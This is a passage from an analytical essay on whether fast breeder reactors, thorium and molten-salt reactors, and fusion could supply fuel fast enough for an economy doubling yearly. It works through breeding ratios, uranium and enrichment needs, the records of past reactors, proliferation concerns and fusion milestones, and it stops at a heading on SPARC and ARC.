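The last row is roughly what MIT's 2011 study of the fuel cycle assumed. *Critique of "The Future of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle"*, published by the Science Council for Global Initiative, which promotes fast reactors, argues that MIT's inventory was about twice too high, its breeding surplus was two or three times too low, and metal fuel doesn't need five years of cooling. These objections fairly reflect what designers think they can build, but nobody has run a power reactor at a breeding ratio of 1.5 or recycled its fuel on a one-year schedule,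 so MIT's assumptions are closer to past experience. The first breeder fleets would probably take 10 to 50 years to double.

Even the best doubling time is far too long for a takeoff. In the nine years that Till and Chang's fleet would take to double, an economy that doubled every year would grow about 500-fold. If such an economy built only breeders, their surplus could supply about a ninth of the start-up fuel that new reactors needed. Better engineering could not shorten the doubling time enough. If a metal-fuelled reactor lost no neutrons, its breeding ratio would be 1.96, and a fleet with 5 tonnes per gigawatt and no fuel outside the core would still take 3.6 years to double. Only a fleet that drew much more power from each kilogram of plutonium could double faster.

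### Starting on enriched uranium

A fast reactor can start on enriched uranium instead of plutonium. In a design described by MIT News, the reactor then makes just enough plutonium to replace what it burns, and operators add only natural or leftover uranium. Such a fleet would grow as fast as miners and enrichers could supply first cores, without waiting for breeders to produce extra plutonium.

Each first core would take a lot of natural uranium and enrichment. One published design for a one-gigawatt reactor needs 29 tonnes of uranium enriched to 18.5 percent, just below the 20 percent limit for civilian fuel. By the formulas used for light-water fuel, with tails of 0.25 percent, that takes about 1,140 tonnes of natural uranium and 1.1 million SWU. The reactor also needs about two yearly refills before its first recycled fuel comes back, which brings the total to about 1,500 tonnes of natural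 uranium and 1.5 million SWU.

| | Light-water reactor | Fast reactor started on enriched uranium |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium to start 1 GWe (tonnes) | 410 | 1,500 |
| Enrichment to start 1 GWe (SWU) | 240,000 | 1.5 million |
| Natural uranium each later year (tonnes) | 170 | none |
| Reactors that identified uranium could supply for life | about 780 | about 5,400 |

The last row is the best argument for fast reactors in a large expansion. The uranium in known deposits could start 5,400 fast reactors, more than the 4,000 needed to keep nuclear power's present share of a tenfold larger energy system. They could then run on leftover uranium for centuries. The estimate assumes that recycling works well enough for every reactor to replace the fissile fuel it uses.

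During the fastest growth, though, light-water reactors would use less ore than fast reactors. A fast reactor started this way saves uranium only after it has run for more than six years, and in a fleet that doubles every year most reactors are younger than that. Such a fleet would use about 2.3 times as much uranium each year as an equal fleet of light-water reactors. The two fleets would use the same amount if they doubled about every four and a half years. Fast reactors therefore suit the later part of an expansion, when growth has slowed, or an economy that is already short of ore.

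Enrichment would be the other limit. The world's entire present capacity could supply first cores and early refills for about 40 new fast reactors a year. Adding 400 GWe in one year would take ten times as much capacity, though enriching one reactor's fuel would use only about three days of its electrical output. The fuel would all be HALEU, and the 40 tonnes or so that American developers may need by 2030 would fill only about one and a half cores.

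The case for breeder reactors depends on recycling their fuel. Fei, Driscoll and Shwageraus (2014) found that fast reactors need about as much natural uranium as light-water reactors if they burn enriched uranium once and then store the spent fuel.

### The plutonium in spent fuel

Spent light-water fuel contains about 1 percent plutonium. Starting one gigawatt of fast reactors takes the plutonium and similar elements from 700 to 1,000 tonnes of spent fuel, so the roughly 300,000 tonnes in storage worldwide could start 300 to 400 GWe, about the capacity of today's nuclear fleet. The total is probably lower, because some of the fuel came from heavy-water reactors and contains less plutonium. As a rule of thumb, Till and Chang say a light-water reactor makes enough plutonium and similar elements in 30 years to start one fast reactor. By that rule, the reactors running when they wrote could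 eventually start about 750 GWe over 60-year lives.

If the fleet doubled every year, the present stock of plutonium would provide one doubling at most, and reprocessing plants would have to extract it first. Ordinary plants chop up the spent fuel, dissolve it in acid and separate the plutonium with solvents. Each of the two plants at La Hague in France handles 800 tonnes of fuel a year, and a plant that size would take about a year to supply a single first core. The world would need 75 such plants to process the whole stock in five years. The two at La Hague cost about $16 billion in 2011 money, and Japan's plant of the same size at Rokkasho cost around $20 billion.

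Argonne developed a process that might be much cheaper. Operators lower chopped metal fuel into a bath of molten salt and pass an electric current through it, which carries uranium and plutonium to an electrode and leaves most of the fission fragments in the salt. Argonne estimated that a plant using this process for one 1.4 GWe fast reactor would cost $120 million, against $620 million for a solvent plant. Till and Chang think an 800-tonne plant for light-water fuel could cost $2.5 billion. That fuel is an oxide and needs an extra step to turn it into metal, and nobody has run the full process at anything like that scale. Reprocessing is a good task for robots because the radiation already forces people to work from behind thick walls.

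Breeders could also send their surplus fuel to light-water reactors instead of saving it for new breeders. This works poorly because, according to *Fusion It is time to color outside the lines* (2024), fueling one light-water reactor takes two fast breeders of the same power running at full breeding rate. The paper proposes breeding the fissile material in fusion plants instead. Each fusion reaction releases a neutron but much less energy than a fission, so a fusion plant could make far more fissile fuel per unit of heat. This would require working fusion plants, which would also have to use some of their neutrons to make their own tritium.

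### Less time outside the reactor

Fuel that sits in a cooling pond is plutonium that cannot start a reactor. Using Till and Chang's metal-fuelled design, with a 5-tonne core, a third of it replaced each year and a ratio of 1.63, the effect of a shorter loop is:

| Years that fuel spends outside the reactor | Inventory (tonnes per GWe) | Years for a fleet to double |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13.3 | 15 |
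| 2 | 8.3 | 9 |
| 1 | 6.7 | 7 |
| 0 | 5 | 5.5 |

Chang says that very fast recycling is unnecessary because calculations of a seven-year doubling time already include two years for reprocessing and refabrication. The Science Council expects metal fuel to need about one year of cooling. Ordinary plants wait longer, partly because strong radiation quickly degrades their solvents, whereas molten salt tolerates it. Robots could speed up the steps after cooling, but the table shows little to gain from this. Cutting the recycling time from two years to one shortens the doubling time by two years.

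Most of the fuel inventory is in the core, and according to the Oak Ridge derivation, getting more power from each kilogram of fuel would shrink that core inventory. Fuel temperatures and sodium flow limit how far designers can raise the power. More intense neutrons would also damage the steel tubes sooner, so the fuel would need recycling more often.

### Forecasts of thousands of breeders

Scientists on the American atomic bomb project first proposed breeders during the Second World War, when they thought uranium was scarce. By the early 1970s governments expected nuclear capacity to double every decade for the foreseeable future. At that rate, light-water reactors alone would have exhausted the known ore, so designers aimed for breeders that could double their fuel in about ten years. In 1974 the IAEA forecast up to 4,450 GWe of nuclear power by 2000. André Giraud, the head of the French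 atomic energy commission, predicted in 1976 that the world would have 540 commercial breeders by 2000 and 2,766 the size of Superphénix by 2025.

No breeder of that size was running in 2000. *Fast Breeder Reactor Programs* (Cochran, Feiveson and colleagues, 2010) gives the most detailed history of what happened instead. It was written for the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of arms-control experts that is critical of plutonium fuel. Gennadi Pshakin, who wrote the chapter on Russia, did not share the others' pessimism about the future of breeders.

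| Reactor | Country | Size (MWe) | In operation | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBR-II | United States | 20 | 1964–1994 | No steam-generator tube leaks in 30 years |
| BN-350 | Kazakhstan | 350 | 1972–1999 | One very large sodium fire |
| Phénix | France | 250 | 1973–2009 | 45 percent of possible output up to 2007 |
| BN-600 | Russia | 600 | since 1980 | Good output, despite 27 sodium leaks and 14 fires by 1997 |
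| Superphénix | France | 1,200 | 1986–1996 | Less than 7 percent of possible output |
| Monju | Japan | 280 | 1994–1995, 2010 | Closed by a sodium fire, abandoned in 2016 |

Superphénix was the only one of commercial size. In May 1987, 16 months after it reached the grid, operators found a large sodium leak in the tank used for moving fuel. They could not repair it. Developing another way to load the core took 10 months, and getting permission to use it took 13 more. In 1990 a faulty compressor let air into the sodium, which took eight months to clean. The roof of the turbine hall collapsed under snow that December. In 1991 France's highest administrative court cancelled the reactor's licence, and it did not run again until 1994. The government of Lionel Jospin closed it for good in 1997, after the Greens had made its closure a central demand.

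Sodium caused only some of these delays, and nearly half of the reactor's lifetime output came in its last year, which fits a first-of-a-kind plant whose operators were learning to run it. But sodium cooling does make many repairs slow. Sodium burns in air, reacts violently with water and is opaque, so workers must often remove fuel, drain the coolant and clean out the residue before they can start. In 1956 the American admiral Hyman Rickover, who built the first nuclear submarines, called sodium-cooled reactors "expensive to build, complex to operate".

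Till and Chang are more hopeful because of EBR-II, where sodium did not corrode the steel. When workers drained the vessel after three decades, cameras showed the builders' chalk marks still on its wall. Its steam generators had double-walled tubes to keep sodium and water apart. However, EBR-II was tiny, and Argonne ran it as a research reactor for much of its life.

### Why the programmes stopped

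The most important reason was cheap uranium. The price had risen from $6 to $40 a pound between 1973 and 1976, but it had fallen to about $15 by the time Superphénix started. Geologists had found more ore, and utilities had ordered far fewer reactors than planned. Breeders save uranium, which is a small part of the cost of nuclear electricity, but they cost more to build. Superphénix cost 2.58 times as much per kilowatt as a French light-water reactor. Till and Chang report that designers expected a follow-up plant to cost about 40 percent more than a light-water one, and Cochran and colleagues found that few people still argued the difference would be less than 25 percent.

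A takeoff might reverse this argument, since uranium would become scarce and robots would make complicated plants cheaper to build. Sodium leaks would matter less if robots could do repairs in weeks. Fast reactors also have a safety problem that water-cooled ones lack. If a light-water reactor loses its water, the chain reaction stops, but in many fast reactors it speeds up when the sodium boils away. Melting fuel could also collapse into a more reactive shape. In 1986 Argonne switched off EBR-II's pumps with its automatic shutdown disabled, and the core expanded as it warmed, which shut the reactor down. Till and Chang calculate that large metal-fuelled reactors would behave the same way, but nobody has tested this.

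Plutonium from breeders could still be used in weapons, however many robots there were. In 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive made with the first plutonium it had separated for its breeder programme, and France used its Phénix breeder to make plutonium for weapons. Breeders are especially suitable for making weapons plutonium because the plutonium in their blankets has a higher share of plutonium-239 than that in ordinary spent fuel. Cochran and colleagues estimate that India's new breeder could make 140 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium a year, enough for 20 to 30 warheads.

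Chang replies that the molten-salt process cannot produce pure plutonium, since other heavy elements always come out with it, and that the work all happens inside a sealed, intensely radioactive cell. Cochran and colleagues, responding to a similar US government proposal, point out that plutonium mixed with those elements is still less than a hundredth as radioactive as the IAEA requires for material to count as self-protecting against theft. They could both be right, because the mixture would be a poor target for thieves but a government that owned the plant could purify it.

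A takeoff would multiply the amount of plutonium being reprocessed. If 4,000 breeders each sent 1.7 tonnes through reprocessing every year, the total would be 6,800 tonnes, more than a million times the amount in the Nagasaki bomb. To catch the theft of one bomb's worth, inspectors would have to notice if about one part in a million went missing. AI might be able to monitor every reprocessing cell continuously, but governments would have to agree to let it.

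### Fast reactors at the end of 2026

The World Nuclear Association's *Fast Neutron Reactors* reports more than 400 reactor-years of experience with fast reactors and notes that many designs consume more fissile material than they make. Most of the fast reactors now running or being built do so.

**India.** The Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor (PFBR), a 500-megawatt plant at Kalpakkam near Chennai, started its first chain reaction on 6 April 2026. Construction began in 2004 and should have taken six years. The physicist M. V. Ramana, a contributor to the 2010 history, said in Down To Earth's *One step closer* that the delay was "an indication that these reactors are quite complicated". In June engineers were still running low-power tests, according to The New Indian Express' *India's first fast breeder reactor nearing power production at Kalpakkam*. DT Next's *BHAVINI seeks transmission line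 operation ahead of Kalpakkam PFBR launch* reported that the operator planned to feed power to the grid in stages from December. The design breeding ratio is only about 1.05, so at 5 tonnes per gigawatt the reactor would take a century to produce enough fuel for a copy of itself.

Russia's BN-800, which joined the BN-600 at Beloyarsk in 2015, has run on a full core of mixed plutonium and uranium oxide since 2022. It is the best working example of a large fast reactor on recycled fuel. Russia built it partly to use up surplus plutonium, and its breeding ratio is below one. Since 2021, Russia has also been building BREST-OD-300 in Siberia, a 300-megawatt reactor cooled by molten lead, which does not burn. It will have a reprocessing plant next to it. Its start has slipped from 2026 to about 2028. Engineers have almost no experience with lead cooling outside Russian submarines, and cost figures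 are scarce, according to *Can They Compete?* (2024).

China began building two 600-megawatt CFR-600 reactors at Xiapu, on the coast of Fujian, in 2017 and 2020. Outside analysts think the first one began running at low power in 2023, on enriched uranium from Russia. China has published very little about it, and in 2025 official lists still showed it as under construction.

**United States.** TerraPower is building Natrium, a 345-megawatt sodium-cooled reactor, in Kemmerer, Wyoming. Work on the non-nuclear parts began in 2024, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission finished its safety review in December 2025. The company aims to start the plant around 2030. Natrium will use its high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU) fuel once and then store the spent fuel, so at first it will save little uranium.

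### Measurements that would decide it

Supporters of breeders mostly rely on calculated breeding ratios, and a measured ratio would be far more persuasive. Measuring it would require running a full-size reactor for several years on fuel recycled from its own core and blanket, while independent inspectors measured the plutonium going in and coming out. A ratio above 1.5, with fuel spending two years outside the reactor, would confirm that a fleet can double in eleven or twelve years. If the ratio were near 1.2, doubling would take around 30 years, and breeders would matter only after a takeoff had ended. The PFBR and the CFR-600 could supply the first new measurements, if India and China publish them, but their designs are unlikely to reach 1.5.

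The key demonstration for yearly growth would be a fast reactor that starts on enriched uranium and then sustains itself on recycled fuel. Natrium could demonstrate the enriched-uranium start by the early 2030s. Recycling needs a reprocessing plant that handles tens of tonnes a year and returns the fuel within about two years, with losses well below one percent in each pass. If both steps worked, the number of fast reactors would depend on ore supply and centrifuge capacity, which robots could expand much faster than a reactor can breed plutonium.

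## Thorium as a second nuclear fuel

Fast breeders cannot make plutonium quickly enough for an economy that doubles every year. People often propose thorium as a way around this limit, because it is about three times as common as uranium in the Earth's crust and can breed fuel in slow-neutron reactors. American reactors split uranium made from thorium as early as the 1960s, but no power station today runs mainly on thorium.

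### From thorium-232 to uranium-233

A thorium-232 nucleus that absorbs a neutron becomes thorium-233, which decays with a half-life of 22 minutes into protactinium-233. Protactinium-233 decays into uranium-233 with a half-life of 27 days, more than ten times as long as the corresponding step in producing plutonium. If the protactinium absorbs another neutron before it decays, the reactor loses both the neutron and a future fuel atom.

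Thorium cannot start a reactor by itself because slow neutrons do not split it. A fissile material has to supply the first neutrons, and uranium-233, the fissile isotope bred from thorium, is practically absent in nature. The first thorium reactors in any programme therefore need enriched uranium or plutonium.

Once a reactor has uranium-233, it can breed with slow neutrons, which ordinary fuel cannot do. Breeding takes more than two neutrons for each one that a fissile atom absorbs, and the mix of uranium-235 and plutonium in a light-water reactor releases only 1.92. Perry and Bauman, in *Reactor Physics and Fuel-Cycle Analyses*, give a figure of 2.23 for a thorium reactor designed at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. One of those neutrons continues the chain reaction. The graphite that slows the neutrons absorbs about 0.05, the liquid that carries the fuel absorbs another 0.05, and leakage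 and other losses take about 0.07. That leaves 1.06 to make new fissile atoms, so a further loss of 0.06 would eliminate the surplus.

### The Shippingport test

The best evidence that thorium can breed comes from Shippingport, a 60-megawatt power station in Pennsylvania cooled by ordinary pressurised water. It ran on a thorium core from autumn 1977 until October 1982. *Water Cooled Breeder Program Summary Report* (Atherton, 1987) describes how the engineers avoided wasting neutrons. The core had 12 six-sided modules, each with a movable centre, called the seed, inside a fixed blanket. The seed was thorium oxide with 5 to 6 percent uranium-233 oxide, and the blanket contained less uranium.

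Operators controlled the power by raising or lowering the seeds, so they needed no neutron-absorbing rods. When the seeds were low, many neutrons escaped into the thorium and the reaction slowed. Raising them brought the uranium-233 closer together, which sped up the reaction.

The core ran for the equivalent of 29,000 hours at full power. Inspectors then measured 524 fuel rods and found that the core contained 1.39 percent more fissile material than at the start, a gain of about seven kilograms on the initial load of 501 kilograms of uranium-233. They found no defective rods.

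This result was measured on a complete core, so it is better evidence than the calculated ratios behind many fast breeder designs. But the gain was so small that the stock of fuel would have taken about 250 years to double, even if operators had recycled it into new cores without losing any. Atherton assumes that each recycling loses 1 percent of the fuel, which would raise the doubling time to about 900 years.

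The designers aimed only to make enough uranium-233 for a replacement core, so that about half of the world's thorium could eventually be split without more mined uranium. Shippingport was a success for an economy of constant size but a poor model for growth, because the uranium-233 for each additional reactor would have had to come from "prebreeders", reactors that burn enriched uranium and make uranium-233 from thorium.

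In *The Future of Nuclear Energy*, Michael Dittmar criticizes the core for needing a very large amount of uranium-233 relative to its power output. Scaled up to one gigawatt, it would have needed 8.4 tonnes, as much as a fast breeder.

### Fuel dissolved in salt

Oak Ridge instead dissolved the fuel in molten fluoride salt. Operators can remove fission fragments from liquid fuel while the reactor runs, before the fragments absorb many neutrons. They can also take out the protactinium and let it decay in a tank, away from the neutrons.

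The Molten-Salt Reactor Experiment, which produced about 8 megawatts of heat, ran from 1965 to 1969. Salt at about 650 degrees flowed through a core of graphite bars. The reactor ran for 9,005 full-power hours on uranium-235. Engineers then replaced the uranium in the salt with uranium-233 and ran the reactor for another 4,167 hours, according to *Module 10 operating experience*, a set of US government training slides. In its last runs, the reactor was available 99.9 percent of the time.

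The Molten-Salt Reactor Experiment showed that uranium-233 works as a fuel in molten salt, but it did not test breeding. Its builders left out the expensive thorium blanket, and the uranium-233 came from other reactors (*Molten-Salt Reactor Experiment*, archived encyclopaedia article).

A breeder reactor was supposed to follow. An early design from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which kept the uranium and thorium in separate streams of salt, would have needed only 0.7 tonnes of fissile material per gigawatt, and a fleet could have doubled in under nine years. But graphite pipes inside the core had to separate the streams, and nobody knew whether they would last. The designers set this version aside in August 1967 to study one that used a single salt, according to Robertson, Smith and colleagues in *Two-Fluid Molten-Salt Breeder Reactor Design Study*.

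The single-salt design was simpler but bred more slowly. Perry and Bauman calculated a breeding ratio of 1.062 and an inventory of 1,478 kilograms for one gigawatt. The yearly surplus was 47 kilograms, or 3.18 percent of the inventory. One reactor would have taken 31 years to fuel another, and a fleet would have doubled in 22 years. Uncertainty in the nuclear data alone meant that the fleet's doubling time could be between about 17 and 29 years.

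Even this small surplus depended on removing xenon and krypton gas from the fuel salt within 20 seconds, protactinium within three days and several other fission products within 50 days. *The Thorium Molten Salt Reactor* calculates that a similar reactor would have a breeding ratio of 1.000 with a six-month cleaning cycle and 0.986 with a one-year cycle, so it could fuel itself, or nearly so, but could not supply another reactor.

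Robertson (1971), in *Conceptual Design Study of a Single-Fluid Molten-Salt Breeder Reactor*, was confident that a prototype could work, but many problems remained unsolved, including the chemical plant, the containment of radioactive tritium, radiation's effect on the metal and graphite, and the repair of equipment full of radioactive salt. The United States never built the breeder, whose graphite would have needed replacing every four years.

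### China's experiment

The only molten-salt reactor running today is China's TMSR-LF1, which stands in the desert near Wuwei in Gansu province and produces 2 megawatts of heat. Construction began in September 2018, and the reactor started its first chain reaction on 11 October 2023, according to World Nuclear News' *Chinese molten salt reactor achieves conversion of thorium-uranium fuel*. The summer before, salt froze in the pipes just before the first fuel went in, and the team feared it had lost more than a decade of work.

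The reactor reached full power in June 2024, and operators added thorium that October. In November 2025 the Shanghai Institute of Applied Physics, which runs it, announced that some of the thorium had turned into uranium-233. The team's evidence was the protactinium-233 it had measured in the reactor, according to China Daily's *China achieves 1st thorium-to-uranium fuel conversion in molten salt reactor*.

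The announcement's claim of a world first holds only for thorium in a molten-salt reactor, because Shippingport had turned thorium into uranium-233 more than 40 years earlier. The Chinese reactor is also far from breeding. It runs on uranium enriched to just under 20 percent and makes about one new fissile atom for every ten it destroys, while an ordinary light-water reactor makes six. Its value is in what engineers can learn from it about salt, metals and chemistry.

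The institute's next step is a 10-megawatt research reactor. *从零起步 他在“无人区”拓荒未来核能* (郭 and 许, 2026) reports that construction had still not begun in August. A demonstration plant of about 100 megawatts should follow around 2035, and Power Magazine reports that commercial plants could come around 2040. The demonstration plant would generate about 40 megawatts of electricity if the 100 megawatts are heat, as World Nuclear News reports.

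### India's three stages

India has little uranium and a lot of thorium, mostly in beach sand. In the 1950s the physicist Homi Bhabha, who founded India's nuclear programme, proposed a three-stage plan to use the thorium. In the first stage, heavy-water reactors burn natural uranium and leave plutonium in their spent fuel. In the second, fast breeder reactors use that plutonium to make more plutonium and, later, uranium-233 from thorium. In the third, reactors run mainly on thorium and uranium-233.

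The breeder at Kalpakkam, which started its chain reaction in April, took India into the second stage. Its blanket initially contains uranium-238 but could also hold thorium, the operator says, according to Shanahan in *First criticality for Indian fast breeder reactor*.

Making that switch earlier leaves less plutonium for new fast breeders, because a neutron absorbed by thorium cannot make plutonium. The Indian Express' *Kalpakkam fast breeder reactor attains criticality* explains that India wants high breeding in the second stage so that capacity can grow faster. Kalpakkam's design breeding ratio of about 1.05 is too low for that. India aims to raise its nuclear capacity from about 8 GWe to 100 GWe by 2047, and nearly all of the increase will have to come from reactors that burn mined uranium.

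### Thorium in existing reactors

Thorium could enter existing reactors sooner as part of a mixed fuel. HALEU would provide the fissile atoms, and some of the thorium would turn into uranium-233 and split in place. Clean Core Thorium Energy, an American company, has developed such a fuel for heavy-water reactors. It began testing pellets in a research reactor in Idaho in 2024, and the US government cleared the technology for export to India in 2025. Keshari (2026) warns in *Thorium Key To India's Nuclear Future* that uranium supplies will come under increasing pressure, which is one reason for India's interest.

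The mixture would leave less spent fuel, but it might not save much uranium. Each kilogram of HALEU takes about 42 kilograms of natural uranium to make. If a fifth of the mixture were HALEU, each kilogram of the mixture would have to release more than eight times as much energy as a kilogram of natural-uranium fuel to save any uranium. The mixture would also add to the demand for HALEU, which is already scarce.

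### Waste, safety and weapons

Thorium fuel makes less of the longest-lived waste, as its advocates say, because uranium-233 has to absorb several more neutrons than uranium-238 before it becomes plutonium or americium, the elements that keep spent fuel dangerous for many thousands of years. However, uranium-233 splits into much the same radioactive fragments as other fuels, and these account for most of the radioactivity in the first few centuries. 蕃新聞's *大陸發展下一代核電 全球首座釷基熔鹽實驗堆 2035年前拚百MW示範發電* (2026), from Taiwan, makes the same point against claims that thorium leaves no waste.

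Molten salt has safety advantages. It works near atmospheric pressure, so a leak would not flash into steam. When the salt overheats, the reaction slows. At TMSR-LF1, a plug of frozen salt would melt if the power failed, and the fuel would drain into a tank where the reaction stops.

Those advantages come from the salt, so a molten-salt reactor that burned only uranium would have them too. Shippingport's thorium core sat in ordinary pressurised water and had neither low pressure nor fuel that could drain away. Drained fuel would still produce heat that the tank had to shed. The salt also spreads radioactive fragments through every pump and heat exchanger, and at 600 to 700 degrees it corrodes metal. Chinese researchers have developed a nickel alloy that they say corrodes much more slowly, but only decades of use could show that a plant made of it would last.

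Uranium-233 can also be used in bombs. In normal reactor fuel it comes mixed with uranium-232, whose decay products give off strong gamma rays that make theft and handling difficult. But a breeder that removes protactinium every few days makes nearly pure uranium-233. Perry and Bauman's design would hold about 100 kilograms of protactinium. The IAEA counts eight kilograms of uranium-233 as enough for one bomb, so the protactinium in a single plant would decay into enough uranium-233 for about a dozen. *Assessing the Risk of Proliferation via Fissile Material Breeding* (2024), which simulated the misuse of fusion plants, found that protactinium's long half-life makes uranium-233 slower to produce than plutonium.

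### How much thorium there is

Estimates of thorium resources are much less reliable than those for uranium, because hardly anyone explores for thorium. It occurs mostly in rare-earth ores, and mining companies usually treat it as an unwanted by-product. Government figures collected by the NEA and IAEA total about 6.4 million tonnes, with the largest share, roughly 850,000 tonnes, in India. These figures combine well-measured deposits with rough guesses. Unlike uranium, thorium barely dissolves in water, so the oceans offer no reserve.

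Estimates of China's thorium differ widely. 蕃新聞 puts the country's proven thorium at 286,000 tonnes, while Kenh14's *Láng giềng Việt Nam phát hiện "kho báu gần như vô hạn"* reports about a million tonnes at one mine, Bayan Obo in Inner Mongolia, and says this thorium could power Chinese homes for 60,000 years.

Splitting a tonne of thorium in an efficient reactor yields about 10 terawatt-hours of electricity. China uses a little over 10,000 terawatt-hours a year, so it would need about 1,000 tonnes of thorium annually. The proven 286,000 tonnes would last about 275 years, but only if breeder reactors split every atom. Another popular figure, 20,000 years, would be correct only if China used 14 tonnes a year. A million tonnes would supply homes alone for about 6,500 years.

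The world's thorium resources of 6.4 million tonnes could supply electricity at today's rate of use for about 2,000 years, but for only ten and a half years if electricity use doubled every year.

### Why more fuel would not mean faster growth

A large thorium reserve helps to fuel reactors that already exist, but starting a new reactor requires fissile material, which thorium provides only as fast as running reactors can convert it. The table compares thorium designs with fast breeders that use plutonium. The doubling times assume that operators put all surplus fuel into new reactors.

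| Design | Fissile material needed (tonnes per GWe) | Breeding ratio | Years for a fleet to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shippingport core, no recycling losses | 8.4 | – | about 250 |
| Molten-salt breeder, 0.5 GWe | 1.65 | 1.04 | 35 |
| Molten-salt breeder, 1 GWe | 1.5 | 1.06 | 22 |
| Molten-salt breeder, 4 GWe | 1.3 | 1.08 | 14 |
| Early design with two salts | 0.7 | – | 9 |
| Fast breeder, ratio 1.2 | 5 | 1.2 | 17 |
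| Fast breeder, metal fuel | 8.3 | 1.63 | 9 |

The best thorium design on paper would double its fuel as fast as the best fast breeder, and the more developed single-salt version would be somewhat slower. Thorium reactors produce far less surplus fuel than fast breeders, but they also need far less to start. Smaller molten-salt reactors breed less fuel because more neutrons escape, which is a drawback for factory production. A fleet of one-gigawatt molten-salt breeders would take 22 years to double, during which an economy that doubled every year would grow about four-millionfold.

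Molten-salt reactors could help with rapid growth more because they need little fuel to start than because thorium is abundant. Starting a one-gigawatt breeder on 1.5 tonnes of uranium-235 would take about 320 tonnes of natural uranium, compared with 410 for a light-water reactor's first core and 1,500 for a fast reactor. After that, the breeder would need only thorium. The uranium in known deposits could start about 25,000 such reactors, and a fleet that doubled every year would use about half as much ore as a fleet of light-water reactors.

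This is a best case because it requires a breeder that nobody has built and a chemical plant that cleans the salt within days. The breeder may also need weapons-grade uranium. HALEU is mostly uranium-238, which would absorb some of the neutrons that thorium would otherwise capture and turn into plutonium, which breeds poorly with slow neutrons. *Conceptual design characteristics of a denatured molten-salt reactor with once-through fueling* describes a reactor that avoids weapons-grade fuel and does little chemical processing. It would not breed a surplus and would need about 3,450 kilograms of uranium-235, at 20 percent enrichment, to start, more than twice the breeder's inventory. With either design, the number of new reactors each year would depend on uranium mines and enrichment plants, however much thorium was available.

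## When fusion power could be ready

Fusion plants would need no uranium or enrichment, so the fuel limits on fission would not apply to them. But no fusion machine has yet generated more electricity than it consumed. Several steps remain, and AI could speed up some more than others.

### What a fusion plant has to achieve

The fuel first has to be hot enough. Deuterium and tritium need a temperature of at least 10 kiloelectronvolts (keV), about 116 million degrees, to fuse fast enough for a power plant. Tokamaks, doughnut-shaped machines that hold plasma in place with magnets, passed that temperature decades ago. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) reports that Japan's JT-60U reached 45 keV, more than 500 million degrees, in 1996.

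The plasma also has to be dense enough and hold its heat long enough. Outside heaters have to replace the heat it loses, with help from the helium nuclei, which carry a fifth of the fusion energy. *Q* is the fusion power divided by the heating power from outside. If radiation losses are small, a steady plasma satisfies:

*n* × *T* × *τ* = 12 *T*² / (*s* × *E* × (1/5 + 1/*Q*))

Here *n* is the number of fuel nuclei per cubic metre, *T* is the temperature, and *τ* is the confinement time, a measure of how slowly heat leaks out. *E* is the energy of one fusion reaction, and *s* measures how readily the nuclei fuse at that temperature. At a fixed temperature, the product on the left must be four times as large for a *Q* of 10 as for a *Q* of 1, and six times as large for a plasma that needs no outside heating.

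Fusion designs can make up for low density by holding heat for longer, or for a short time by using denser fuel. At the National Ignition Facility (NIF), a laser laboratory in California, the fuel is extremely dense but stays compressed for less than a billionth of a second. ITER, the large international tokamak under construction in France, should hold its heat for 3.7 seconds at a far lower density. Wurzel and Hsu warn that density and time cannot make up for low temperature in the same way, so a company can report a high product from a plasma that is too cold to produce much energy.

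When *Q* exceeds 1, fusion releases more energy than the heaters put into the plasma. NIF passed this point in December 2022, when 2.05 megajoules of laser light produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy. Its record, from April 2025, is 8.6 megajoules from 2.08, a *Q* of 4.1. No tokamak has reached a *Q* of 1. The closest was JET, a European machine in England, which produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from 26 megawatts of heating in 1997, a *Q* of 0.63.

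Producing net electricity requires a much higher *Q*, because both the heaters and the turbine lose energy. If the heaters turn half their electricity into plasma heat and the turbine turns 40 percent of all the heat into electricity, a plant needs a *Q* of 4 just to run its heaters. At a *Q* of 10, the heaters would still use 45 percent of the plant's electricity, and magnets, pumps and refrigerators would use more. At a *Q* of 50, the heaters would use about 10 percent.

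Laser fusion results are much further from break-even. NIF's lasers used about 422 megajoules of electricity for the 2022 shot, according to TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026). With lasers that inefficient, a plant would need a *Q* above 500. Modern lasers might be 10 percent efficient, which would lower the required *Q* to about 24.

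A fusion plant also has to sustain its output. The French tokamak WEST held a plasma for 22 minutes in February 2025, according to Machine Herald (2026), but it used no tritium and produced no useful fusion power. JET's largest energy release, 69 megajoules in 2023, came from a pulse of a few seconds at a *Q* of 0.37. A laser plant would need to fire roughly 5 to 20 times a second, according to OKDiario's *California fires the world’s largest energy laser at a target*, but NIF had achieved ignition only ten times by October 2025.

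The reactor walls are the next problem. Fusion neutrons carry about seven times as much energy as typical fission neutrons. They knock atoms in steel out of position and create helium inside it, which makes the metal brittle. Engineers measure the damage in displacements per atom. A planned 1.1-gigawatt plant called ARC would have a plasma about 4.6 metres from its central axis, which implies around 300 square metres of wall and 3 megawatts of neutron power on each square metre. A year at full power would cause about 30 displacements per atom in the steel, while ITER's walls will take only about three in the machine's whole life.

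Finally, a plant has to run for most of the year, as fission reactors do. One older cost estimate in *Too cheap to meter?* (2026) assumes that a large tokamak plant would be available 60 percent of the time at first and 78 percent later. Nobody has run a fusion plant, so these figures are untested. Mohamed Abdou, an engineer at UCLA, expects a failure inside the plasma chamber to shut a plant down for months. If a failure happened after every 12 months of running and took four months to repair, the plant would run at most 75 percent of the time.

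| Step | What a plant needs | Best result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 10 to 20 keV | 45 keV (JT-60U, 1996) |
| *Q* in a laser machine | above 24, with good lasers | 4.1 (NIF, 2025) |
| *Q* in a tokamak | above 10, and preferably far higher | 0.63 (JET, 1997) |
| Net electricity | hundreds of megawatts | none |
| Duration | many minutes at full fusion power | 22 minutes without tritium (WEST, 2025) |
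| Walls | tens of displacements per atom a year | no test with fusion neutrons at this level |
| Availability | about 80 percent | none |

The plant must also make its own tritium, which nobody has done outside a laboratory. *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) describes the combination of density, temperature and confinement as only one of many equally important factors in whether a design can become a commercial plant. Public attention has gone mostly to the early steps because those are where records have been set.

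### SPARC and ARC

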